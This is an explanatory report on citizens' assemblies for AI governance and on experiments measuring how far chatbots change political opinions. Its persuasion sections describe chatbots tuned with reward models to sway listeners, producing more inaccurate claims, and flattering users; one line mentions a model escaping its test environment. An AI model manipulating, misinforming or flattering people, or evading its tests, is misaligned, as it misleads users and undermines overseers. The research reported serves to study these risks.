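An authority can receive an assembly's recommendations, answer them with reasons, adopt some of them, and implement those, with each step a higher degree of uptake than the last. Even implementation does not prove that the assembly made a difference, because the authority might have done the same without it.

The Snohomish council had promised to receive the recommendations formally. HeraldNet's editorial, published before the assembly met, said the council was also expected to explain which proposals it would or would not implement, and why. Mead said in *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies* (Sanford, 2026) that the council probably could not adopt everything, but that it would be a disappointment if it simply filed the recommendations away. Assembly members were to present their report on 8 July. A few days later, *Snohomish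 County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reported that the council had recognized their work, which does not commit it to any action. New America's announcement of a November discussion, with both sponsors among the speakers, mentions the 35 recommendations but no county rule that resulted from them.

The members therefore had more control over their recommendations than participants in the company consultations did, but not clearly more effect, since Anthropic trained a model on its participants' principles. The county, however, is accountable to residents, who can attend its hearings and vote against council members who ignore the report.

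An outside evaluation could help settle how well the process worked. FIDE North America, an organisation that specialises in citizens' assemblies, agreed to carry one out. But it also advised on the design, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*, so it would be judging some of its own advice.

The organisers describe the assembly as the first on AI, which can be true only of the United States. Belgium's government convened a citizens' panel on AI while the country held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union in the first half of 2024. Sixty people chosen by lot met over three weekends between February and April to discuss how the EU should approach AI. Their mandate was much broader than Snohomish's, because the EU makes rules for developers. But EU negotiators had already agreed on the main terms of the AI Act, the EU's central law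 on the subject, in December 2023, and the European Parliament approved it in March 2024, while the panel was still meeting. The panel's general messages about how Europe should develop and use AI could inform later policy or how authorities applied the Act, but they came too late to change what the Act required.

In 2019 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, helped to commission two citizens' juries, which are small citizens' assemblies, in Coventry and Manchester. Each had 18 members and lasted five days. The jurors considered the narrow question of what to do when a more accurate AI system is harder to explain. They mostly preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients, but gave explanations at least as much weight in recruitment and criminal justice. The regulator was working with the Alan Turing Institute, a national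 research centre, on guidance about explaining AI decisions. The guidance, published in 2020, drew on the juries' work and told organisations to consider the context when deciding what to explain. It was not binding law, but it is a clearer example of public advice being used than either Snohomish or Belgium, probably because the regulator consulted the public before writing the guidance and asked about a choice it still had to make.

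Later legislation may resemble an assembly's recommendations without having been much influenced by them. The Canadian Citizens' Assemblies on Democratic Expression, convened by a think tank, proposed a digital services regulator, a digital ombudsperson's office and transparency in algorithmic decisions, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. In 2024 the Canadian government introduced a bill to create a digital safety commission and an ombudsperson, but it lapsed in January 2025 before Parliament passed it. Other groups had also asked for a regulator, so it is hard to say how much the assemblies contributed to the bill.

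### How far the design protects members from influence

Selection by lot is probably a citizens' assembly's strongest protection against influence by AI companies. A company that wants to influence a legislature knows who the legislators are and when they will next need campaign money. It can't know who will sit in an assembly until the draw, and the members don't need campaign money because they don't run for re-election.

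Facilitation protects members' equal standing in discussion. In Snohomish, members often worked in pairs before speaking in larger groups, so that someone who was shy or had never heard of a language model could contribute alongside a software engineer. But facilitators who can bring a talkative member back to the question can also redirect a member who thinks it is the wrong question, as Rhodes found.

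*Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) describes a similar problem in more detail. It evaluates a Brussels jury of about 20 residents that discussed an imagined AI system for sharing out electricity during a shortage. Pop Stefanija and Heyman, who had helped to plan the jury, studied 24 hours of transcripts, observers' notes, and surveys taken before and after it. They found that the jury included people whom expert-led AI ethics usually leaves out and helped them make sense of the issue, but that it also narrowed the problem and discouraged some ways of knowing. The scenario already delegated the decision to automated agents, and the jurors were asked which households and values should have priority, and under what conditions. They could restrict the system, but the format gave them little room to ask whether the city needed it. Pop Stefanija and Heyman conclude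 that such a jury risks affirming the technology it is supposed to examine. Whoever writes the question can tilt the discussion this way by accident, without any company interfering.

An assembly's length also helps, because someone who hears a misleading claim on the first weekend has several weeks to check it and raise objections. But members spend those weeks at home with their usual feeds and chatbots. Courts commonly tell jurors not to research a case on their own, whereas assemblies usually encourage members to be curious. A member may ask a chatbot about facial recognition between sessions and repeat the answer at the next one, and neither the facilitators nor the other members can tell where it came from. If the assembly used AI tools to summarise or guide the discussion, AI would influence the procedure as well.

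Balanced evidence may be the weakest protection when the subject is AI. Many of the people who understand the newest systems work for the companies that make them or depend on those companies for funding or access. Organisers can invite one speaker from the industry and one critic, but both may have to rely on facts that the companies chose to release. Disclosing speakers' interests would let members discount what they hear, and letting members call their own witnesses would help correct a poor selection of speakers, but neither step would give members information that only the companies have.

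An assembly therefore reduces the influence of AI and its makers but does not remove it. This counts against lock-in, because members who have heard opposing arguments and have 40 hours to discuss them are better able to notice bias than a voter alone with a chatbot. It does not show that a whole country could do the same.

### A global assembly on the pace of AI

The most ambitious proposal for an assembly concerns frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Yale political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, propose a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of both the companies and national governments. The two had already defended random selection as a way to govern AI in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way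 to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023).

Landemore and Tang's essay responds to an unusual agreement. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI models to improve more slowly and promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access to Anthropic's systems that employees have. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours and made the same promise. Landemore and Tang argue that the companies still cannot simply slow down, because American companies are racing one another within a larger race between the United States and China. American companies and officials also use the fear that China will win if America slows down as their main argument against binding rules.

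Landemore and Tang think the AI race is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how many people would describe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. In a stag hunt, a game named after a story in Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, and then the stag escapes. Nobody prefers the hare, but a hunter will take it if he doubts the others will stay. Here the stag is a pace slow enough to make AI safe, and the hare is the lead that one company or country gains by racing.

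An example with invented numbers shows why trust matters so much. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each developer, racing is worth 3 whatever the others do, and slowing down while another developer races is worth 0. If p is the probability that all the others slow down, slowing down has an expected value of 4p, which beats racing only if p is above 75%. With five other developers, each independently 95% likely to keep its word, p is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so slowing down is just worthwhile. If each is 90% likely, p falls to about 59% and a sensible developer races, even though all six would prefer a shared slowdown.

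In a stag hunt, nobody has to force the players to cooperate, but each needs good evidence that the others are cooperating. Landemore and Tang say this requires verification and a witness whom all sides find credible. The promised evaluators would provide some verification, since they could see whether a company was keeping to the agreed pace. But the companies appoint these evaluators and set the risk thresholds they apply, so a rival company has little reason to trust their findings, and a rival government has even less.

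The argument depends on the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 5 in the example, a developer would race even if it were certain everyone else would slow down, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Landemore and Tang assume that a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, including the leader. A government that expects the lead to be permanent, or thinks the danger is small, would reject that assumption. Better evidence about its rivals would not change its choice, so an agreement would need penalties as well as a witness.

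### Who would convene it, and who would obey

An assembly independent of companies and governments still needs someone to create it. If the United Nations did so, the assembly would be widely recognized, but the UN's members are governments, including the two in the outer race. A foundation could act faster, but one whose wealth comes from technology would invite suspicion. Several funders with different interests, a public lottery and published accounts would help, although each government would still have to accept the arrangement.

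A fair lottery might make the assembly's result harder for some governments to accept. In an assembly of 100 people drawn in proportion to the world's population, about 17 would come from China and 4 from the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based. The US government could easily regard the result as foreign control of an American industry. Members from authoritarian countries might also fear punishment at home for what they said, which would violate the first deliberative condition, freedom from coercion.

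A campaign called the Citizens' Track on AI is taking a more gradual route. It wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to be central to international AI governance. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Global Citizens' Assembly, and Connected by Data is its interim secretariat. In July 2026 the campaign published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN process, and in September it held workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. Citizens' recommendations are more likely to be taken up if they feed into a process that governments already attend, but this approach gives up some of the independence that Landemore and Tang want.

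A global assembly could not force anyone to obey it. If developers are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to keep to the agreed pace as long as the others do, a trusted public statement that all of them were doing so could be enough to sustain the agreement. But the assembly would also have to announce any breach it found, which would give the other developers a reason to start racing again. Governments would then have to act, because only they could compel a company to stop.

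Assemblies are also slow. In Snohomish, the first session came about ten months after the council's vote, and the sessions then ran for five weeks, all for advice on one county's use of AI. A standing assembly with rotating members could respond faster, but members who serve for years become known, and companies could then lobby them.

Secrecy may be a harder problem, because evidence about the pace of AI includes trade secrets and details of dangerous capabilities. If assembly members see this evidence in confidence, the public cannot check the reasons for their verdict, but if members don't see it, they have to take the evaluators' word for it. Either way, ordinary citizens cannot inspect a model themselves, so as witnesses they would largely be vouching for the experts who can.

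These difficulties affect some tasks more than others. Assemblies are well suited to questions of value, such as how much risk to accept in return for faster medical research, because these require time and varied experience more than technical skill. An opinion poll is not enough for such questions, since it gives only broad indications of how the public might judge a proposal, as Frazier (2026) remarks when introducing an interview with Tang in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*. Assemblies are badly suited to diagnosing an incident, such as finding out why a model escaped its test environment, because the work is urgent, specialised and often confidential. They are also too slow to choose the response to an emergency, but they could decide beforehand what officials may do in one and for how long, and review afterwards whether officials stayed within those limits.

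The proposal is most plausible if an assembly, rather than the companies, sets the limits on pace and risk, evaluators measure whether developers keep to them, and a public authority acts on breaches. The assembly would later review how the evaluators and the authority had behaved. This would give the public less control than setting the pace directly, but it would address the complaint that companies define the thresholds by which evaluators judge them.

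### Lafont's objection

Even a perfectly run assembly excludes nearly everyone. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that those excluded have no good reason to defer to the assembly's members, because they have not heard the evidence or taken part in the discussion, and they cannot vote the members out. Accepting a result simply because an assembly reached it would be blind deference, which Lafont considers incompatible with self-government.

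Lafont disputes the argument that because an assembly's members resemble the public, their conclusions are what the public would have concluded. She replies that deliberation changes the members. They may start with the public's opinions, but those are the uninformed opinions that the assembly was meant to improve. By the end their opinions may be better, but they are no longer the public's. Moralez, for example, arrived in Snohomish wanting to stop the county's use of AI and left thinking that impossible. A neighbour who still wants to stop it can reasonably ask why Moralez's change of mind should count as the neighbour's own.

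Defenders of mini-publics answer that people already defer to others on most political questions. Few voters read the bills that their representatives pass, and hardly anybody outside an AI company has a say in its rules. If people know that an assembly's members had no stake in the outcome, heard both sides and still agreed by a large majority, they have some evidence that the conclusion is sound, so they aren't deferring blindly. An assembly can also advise while the public decides. In Ireland, a citizens' assembly recommended ending the country's constitutional ban on abortion in 2017, and voters chose to end it in a referendum the following year.

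The defenders' reply works well for Snohomish, where elected council members decide after public hearings and residents can oppose any of the 35 recommendations. It works less well for a global assembly with real power over the pace of AI, because no world electorate exists to confirm or reverse its decisions. Lafont would keep mini-publics and supports using them to contest existing policies, warn of neglected problems and start a wider debate in which everyone else can make up their own minds.

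If that is the right use, an assembly on AI cannot replace the wider debate, because its recommendations gain democratic authority only when people outside it consider them. Many of those people will ask a chatbot what the recommendations mean and whether they are sensible. Researchers have begun to measure how much a chatbot's answer can change a person's opinion.

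## Experiments on how far chatbots change political opinions

Between December 2024 and May 2025, adults in the UK held more than 91,000 text conversations with chatbots instructed to change their minds about a political issue. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues reported the results in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025. Many people took part more than once, so the 76,977 participants in the three experiments were 42,357 different people. The chatbots ran on 19 large language models and argued about 707 issues in areas such as healthcare, immigration and taxation.

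Each participant rated their agreement with statements about one issue on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. The chatbot then argued for a position the researchers had chosen. The participant could leave after two exchanges or continue for up to ten, and the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. Afterwards the participant rated the same statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the persuasive effect is the difference, in points, between the two groups' average final ratings.

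The average effect was 9.4 points, or 15.2 among people who initially disagreed with the chatbot's position. Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was enough to move people by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 points more. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, perhaps because a gap of 3 points is hard to detect without a very large sample. A month after the conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

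### Four levers

Hackenburg and colleagues tested what makes one chatbot more persuasive than another by varying four things that a developer or a campaign could change.

Post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable chatbot, made the largest difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the researchers believe the two are the same size and differ only in their post-training. The team also tried to train for persuasion directly. Teaching models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier dialogues had no measurable effect. It worked better to use a reward model, a second model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the listener. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This method added 2.3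 points to the 7.3-point effect of freely available models, but only about 0.6 to the effect of commercial ones.

Adding a reward model made a small version of Meta's Llama at least as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. Anyone with modest computing resources could probably build something similar, so a rule that applied only to the largest developers would miss some very persuasive systems.

The second lever is prompting, the instructions a chatbot receives before the conversation starts. The researchers tested eight prompts. The basic prompt only told the chatbot to be as persuasive as possible, while others prescribed a strategy from research on campaigning. An instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. Two strategies did worse than the basic prompt: appealing to the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing,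 in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views at length. Canvassers have changed minds with both techniques, so the problem may be how chatbots carry them out.

A model's scale mattered less than either. Each tenfold increase in the computation used for initial training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. The researchers found no reliable gain from scale among commercial models, whose developers all use different post-training.

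Personalisation mattered least, despite much public worry about campaigns that tailor messages to each voter. Giving the model a participant's opinions and reasons, and in the later experiments also facts such as age, gender and party, added 0.4 points on average. No version added more than 1 point. Argyle and colleagues likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But neither team tested a chatbot with access to months of someone's conversations, which would know far more about that person.

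### Information density and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of these differences to information density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 such claims from the transcripts, and another model searched the web and scored each one for accuracy from 0 to 100. On a subset of the material, professional fact-checkers mostly agreed with the models' counts and scores.

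Prompts that produced more claims generally produced larger shifts in opinion, and each additional claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. The correlation across prompts was strong at 0.77, but its margin of error ranged from 0.09 to 0.99, so the relationship could also be weak. The prompts may also have changed other things about the conversations, such as their tone.

Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, meaning they scored above 50. But several of the changes that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was prompted to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. Its accuracy was also about 12.5 points lower than that of the less persuasive August version.

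The conversations that combined the most effective settings moved people by 15.9 points on average and initial opponents by 26.1. They contained an average of 22.5 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate, while the average conversation had 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. Multiplying these averages gives roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one, but also about sixteen accurate claims instead of five.

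The false claims do not seem to have made these chatbots more persuasive. When the team told one model to make things up, it produced slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, a senior author of the study, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Rand suspects that a chatbot pushed to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts inventing them.

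If so, developers could reduce the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy. Two results from the same experiments support this. Training on successful dialogues raised accuracy by nearly 5 points without making the models less persuasive, and among models with identical post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

### Experiments during three elections

Opinions about candidates might be harder to change than opinions about policies, because voters often have strong party loyalties. Hause Lin, Rand and colleagues tested this in the United States, Canada and Poland, in a study *Nature* published at the same time as the British one. Participants chatted with an AI that argued for one of two candidates, chosen at random. They knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

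The American experiment took place about two months before the 2024 presidential election, with 2,306 participants. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that the chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The chatbot supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections, chatbots moved opposing voters about 10 points. The American effects may have been smaller because most people had little left to learn about Trump.

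One in 11 Canadians who talked with a chatbot supporting Mark Carney changed the vote they said they would cast, as did one in 13 of those whose chatbot supported Pierre Poilievre, according to a policy brief from Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. These are stated intentions, which people can easily change again before polling day.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on both studies, notes that about a third of the effect remained a month later. As in Britain, much of the chatbots' persuasiveness came from facts, and a chatbot that could not use them became far less persuasive. Most of the claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, even though they were told to stick to facts.

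### Comparisons with human persuaders

Whether these shifts are large depends on what human campaigners achieve under the same conditions. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds. Its two experiments, in August and November 2025, had 19,145 American participants and covered a $15 minimum wage and whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that states charge their residents.

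On college fees, the video raised the share of people supporting the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. On the minimum wage, a technical fault left the video blank, so Chen and colleagues adjusted the result of an earlier experiment to fit their participants. This gave 5.9 points for the video, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. These figures count people who moved into support or opposition, so they are not comparable with the British averages on a 100-point scale.

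In the November experiment, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive model at 18.7 points and xAI's Grok 4 the least at 11.8, with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 in between. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, using an older Claude model, found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. The November comparison with short videos somewhat favours the chatbots, because a typical conversation contained more than 600 words from the model, several times what a speaker can say in a minute. It shows that a chatbot conversation persuades more than a short video, but not that it persuades more per minute.

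The benchmark also casts doubt on whether dense information makes chatbots more persuasive. Chen and colleagues used the prompt that had worked best in Britain and found no overall benefit. It seemed to help Claude and Grok but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. The amount of evidence and numbers in a conversation was almost unrelated to how far the participant's opinion moved. Suggesting an action, such as phoning a representative, was most strongly related to opinion change, but chatbots may simply make such suggestions to people who already seem persuaded.

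Later experiments gave the theory better support. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. Coaching, which let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, did not significantly improve their results.

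The AI normally wrote nearly 300 words almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it no longer did better than the coached debaters. This is good evidence that the AI's advantage comes from how much it can write in the time available. It is weaker evidence that the advantage comes from the number of claims in particular, because shorter replies also leave out explanations, examples and answers to objections.

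### Illustration: from one conversation to a population

An effect on people who talk with a chatbot is not an effect on a country, because most people may never have such a conversation. The simplest estimate for a whole population is:

average shift in the population = share of people who have the conversation × average shift among those people

As a hypothetical example, suppose 5% of adults discuss a proposed law with a persuasive chatbot and each conversation moves them by 10 points. The average shift across the population is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points. If 40% of the effect remains after a month, as in the British experiments, the shift falls to 0.2 points. If half of all adults had the conversation, the average shift would be 5 points at first and 2 points after a month.

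The estimated initial shift of 0.5 points assumes that every chatbot argues for the same side. If 70% of the conversations supported the law and 30% opposed it, with equal effect, the two sides would partly cancel out and the initial shift would be 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.2 points, even though the chatbots had influenced just as many people. The share of people reached and the balance between the sides can matter more than whether a conversation moves someone by 8 points or 12, but the experiments measured only the effect per conversation.

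The calculation also leaves out what participants tell their friends and the effect of repeated conversations, each of which could add to the shift or have less effect than the last. A shift of 0.2 points on an opinion scale does not translate directly into votes. It could decide a close referendum if the people who moved were nearly undecided, but it might change no votes if they were already committed.

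### How far the results carry outside a survey

Most of these participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and they may be unusually willing to read long messages on a screen. Hackenburg and colleagues got nearly the same British results after weighting the sample to match the population's age, sex and education. They also cite earlier work that found similar patterns in paid online participants and representative samples. They concede that this evidence supports comparisons between chatbots better than it supports the exact size of the effects.

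Paid participants might also say what they think the researchers want to hear. A September 2026 follow-up to the experiments with debaters found that, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's remaining effect counts against the idea that participants were just trying to please the researchers, because people have little reason to keep up a polite answer for months.

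Getting people's attention is a harder problem for campaigns. The British participants stayed for seven exchanges when they could have left after two with their full fee, so the conversations evidently held their interest. But they had already agreed to take part in a study, whereas a campaign's chatbot has to persuade busy strangers to start talking. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) described different kinds of campaign contact to 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the UK. People found contact by an AI less acceptable than contact by a human and thought worse of the organisation behind it. They also disliked openly persuasive contact. However, the study did not find that the use of AI consistently reduced people's stated willingness to take part, so disapproval may not keep everyone away.

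Instructing the chatbots to argue for one side may be fairly realistic, because a campaign would give its chatbot the same instruction. But it limits what the experiments can show about ordinary assistants that nobody has told to persuade.

The experiments also leave out the rival parties, journalists and friends who might answer a chatbot in a real election. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested one kind of answer. ChatGPT talked with 2,144 Americans and tried to correct a mistaken belief they held about economic policy. Some first read a short message saying that the model was biased against their party, which reduced ChatGPT's effect on their beliefs by 28%. Rivals can therefore weaken a chatbot's influence, although most of it remained in this study. But the warning made people less responsive to accurate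 information, so attacking a chatbot's credibility doesn't necessarily improve the debate.

There is little evidence from outside surveys. Hackenburg and colleagues say that campaigns reportedly now use AI to exchange text messages with voters. The researchers came closest to measuring real behaviour by letting participants donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with either an AI or a professional canvasser. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. Donating a small bonus in a study is very different from voting, and none of these teams tracked whether or how people voted after talking with a real campaign's chatbot.

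### Which deliberative conditions are at stake

People who change their minds this easily may still be deliberating. Deliberation requires openness to reasons, and these participants responded more to facts than to stories or moral appeals, even when the facts favoured a side they opposed. Vargiu and Nai find the success of polite, evidence-based argument somewhat encouraging.

How encouraging this is depends on why the number of claims matters, if it does. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations that their data cannot separate. Each claim may add a little weight, or a long list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular listener. In both cases people are responding to reasons. The third explanation is that listeners may take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the claims themselves. A chatbot could then persuade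 people by making more claims than anyone can check.

Access to relevant information is more clearly at risk. In the experiments with debaters, people could hardly tell when they were hearing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether listeners thought the persuader had lied or made things up, and false claims made people feel they had learned a lot as reliably as true ones did. Argyle, in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, points out that the better argument can prevail only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. A chatbot instructed to win an argument doesn't provide that range of information, even when everything it writes is true, because its instructions give it no reason to include the best evidence for the other side.

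This also bears on freedom from manipulation. A reward model selects each reply for its predicted effect on the listener's opinion, whether or not the reply is a good reason for that opinion. Human campaigns also test their slogans for effect, but they cannot compare a dozen answers to one voter's question before sending the best. Few people would call it manipulation if the selected reply was accurate and fair, but nothing in the method favours such replies, and the listener never sees the rejected ones.

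Equal standing depends on who has these tools. The result with the small Llama model suggests that poorer groups could have them too, and Hackenburg and colleagues think cheap persuasion might help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals. But they warn that even with equal access, power would remain with the companies that build the models, since they can decide which positions their models will argue for.

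The experiments therefore strongly support the claim that chatbots can change political opinions, but they cannot settle whether chatbots tilt opinion in a particular direction, because the researchers chose the positions the chatbots argued for and spread them across the political spectrum. The most obvious place to look for a tilt is a subject in which the chatbots' makers have a stake, such as AI regulation.

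## A test of what chatbots do to opinions about chatbot rules

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) examined how people's opinions about chatbot rules change when they discuss the rules with chatbots that nobody has told to persuade. In the study, 4,088 Americans discussed 65 policy proposals with six widely used models. Six of the twelve topics concerned taxes, benefits, energy and elections, and the other six concerned chatbots themselves, such as how humanlike they should be and which sources they should cite. The 36 chatbot proposals came from Meta's 2023 forum, so the researchers already knew how a weekend of organised deliberation had changed Americans' opinions of them.

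### A Deliberative Poll as the standard

Measuring whether a chatbot changes opinions is much easier than judging whether the change is good. People who disagree about a wealth tax will also disagree about which way a chatbot should move opinion on it. Hewitt and colleagues try to avoid this dispute by choosing a process that both sides could accept as a fair way to change one's mind. They then compare the chatbot's effect on opinion with that of the process.

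They chose the Deliberative Poll because they think it largely avoids three common worries about chatbots. The first is political bias, but talking with people who disagree is not tied to any party. The second is influence unrelated to the truth, but participants read balanced material and question competing experts. The third is loss of autonomy, but participants change their minds mainly because they recognise reasons they endorse.

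Hewitt and colleagues take it as prima facie evidence that a chatbot's influence is acceptable if conversations with it move opinion on the same proposals in the same directions as a Deliberative Poll did. If the directions differ, somebody should find out why. They do not want developers to use the benchmark as a training target, which seems wise, since a model trained to reproduce known poll results might learn to push people towards those results without giving them good reasons.

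### The experiment and the travel group

Participants came from Prolific. Each rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, chatted with a randomly chosen model, and rated the proposals again. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek's V3.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic, starting from an editable message that asked the chatbot to be a discussion partner. The model's only standing instruction in these chats was not to disclose its name or maker. On average, the chats lasted ten minutes and participants sent 6.6 messages.

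The remaining quarter, the control group, chatted about travel. This group is especially useful for the proposals on chatbots, because an enjoyable, friendly chat on any topic may make people think better of chatbots and support looser rules for them. People may also answer differently the second time because the first questionnaire made them think. The travel group had a chat and answered both questionnaires but didn't discuss the proposals, and the changes in its opinions had no detectable relationship to the changes in the polls.

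This suggests that discussing the topic made the difference. But the travel group had only about 85 people per topic, compared with about 255 who discussed the topic, so a real relationship would be harder to detect in it. The comparison also can't show whether the chatbots wrote fairly about the topic.

### How opinions moved

Among people who discussed chatbot rules, 43.8% said the conversation had changed their views, compared with 44.0% of those who discussed other topics. The average participant moved 1.30 points on the chatbot proposals and 0.94 on the others, perhaps because fewer people had settled opinions about chatbots.

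These averages count movement in either direction, so they don't show how far public opinion as a whole moved. Part of the movement is noise, because people rarely mark the same point on a scale twice. But the people who discussed their topic moved significantly more than the travel group, though less than participants in earlier experiments whose chatbots were instructed to persuade.

Hewitt and colleagues compared the chats with the polls by calculating the average change in support for each proposal. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain it in the chats. If there were no real relationship, one at least this strong would appear by chance about 1 time in 100 for the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01) and 1 time in 50 for the others (p = 0.02).

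The standard deviation of people's answers, a measure of how widely they are spread, fell by about 0.13 points in the polls but rose by about 0.1 in the chats. This rise was not significantly different from the change in the travel group (p = 0.07), so it is uncertain whether the conversations themselves drove people apart. It is clearer that the chats did not reduce polarisation as the polls had. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls and hardly changed in the chats.

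### Whether all chatbots have the same influence

The six models barely differed in their effect on opinions. They differed significantly on only one topic, emissions targets, and that difference was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for having run twelve tests. Participants rated GPT-5 as less accurate, compelling and enjoyable than most of the other models, but this made little difference to how much their opinions changed.

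If chatbots influence people in the same way, a voter who checks one chatbot's answer against another's gains little, because both would repeat the same errors. But the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences between chatbots. The participants were divided among twelve topics and six models, so only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model.

Other tests have found large differences between models' answers to political questions. A Washington Post analysis found that 93% of Gemini's answers presented both sides, while 70% of DeepSeek's gave only a left-leaning argument, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*. The Ukrainian news report *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) describes a study that pressed two models to name a candidate in each of almost 500 races in the 2026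 US midterm elections. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%.

These results don't necessarily contradict those of Hewitt and colleagues. In the election study, models had to name a single candidate and were queried through the interface for software developers, while the consumer apps refused to answer. Two models that choose different candidates when they have to pick one may still offer similar facts to someone thinking through a question about energy. But the similarity Hewitt and colleagues found may not extend to other subjects or newer models.

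### From the same direction to legitimate influence

Hewitt and colleagues call their benchmark procedural because it concerns how opinions change, not which opinions are right. But they measure the outcome of the chats. On Cohen's account, a procedure confers legitimacy because people exchange reasons as equals, and a different procedure does not gain that legitimacy by reaching a similar result. Participants in a Deliberative Poll have to face other citizens who disagree and may have more to lose, whereas a chatbot has no such stake and talks with one person at a time.

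Hewitt and colleagues accept that chatbots may change minds through different mechanisms. They suggest that sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, may explain why the chats did not reduce polarisation, but they did not test this. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on chatbot design, reports an experiment in which sycophantic chatbots endorsed users' views almost 50% more often than other people did, and users preferred these chatbots.

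Flattery could produce the same average change as deliberation. Suppose four people rate a proposal at 2, 4, 6 and 8, an average of 5. After deliberating, they rate it at 4, 5, 7 and 8, so the average rises to 6 and their ratings are closer together. If they talked with a flattering chatbot instead, they might rate it at 2, 4, 8 and 10. The average would also be 6, but only the people who already liked the proposal would have changed their ratings.

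Flattery is unlikely to explain the whole result. If chatbots just agreed with everyone, opponents of a proposal would become firmer opponents whether or not it had gained support in the polls. But the relationship with the polls held among people who started with similar attitudes, and within each party. The conversations therefore seem to have depended partly on the merits of each proposal, or at least on the arguments usually made about it.

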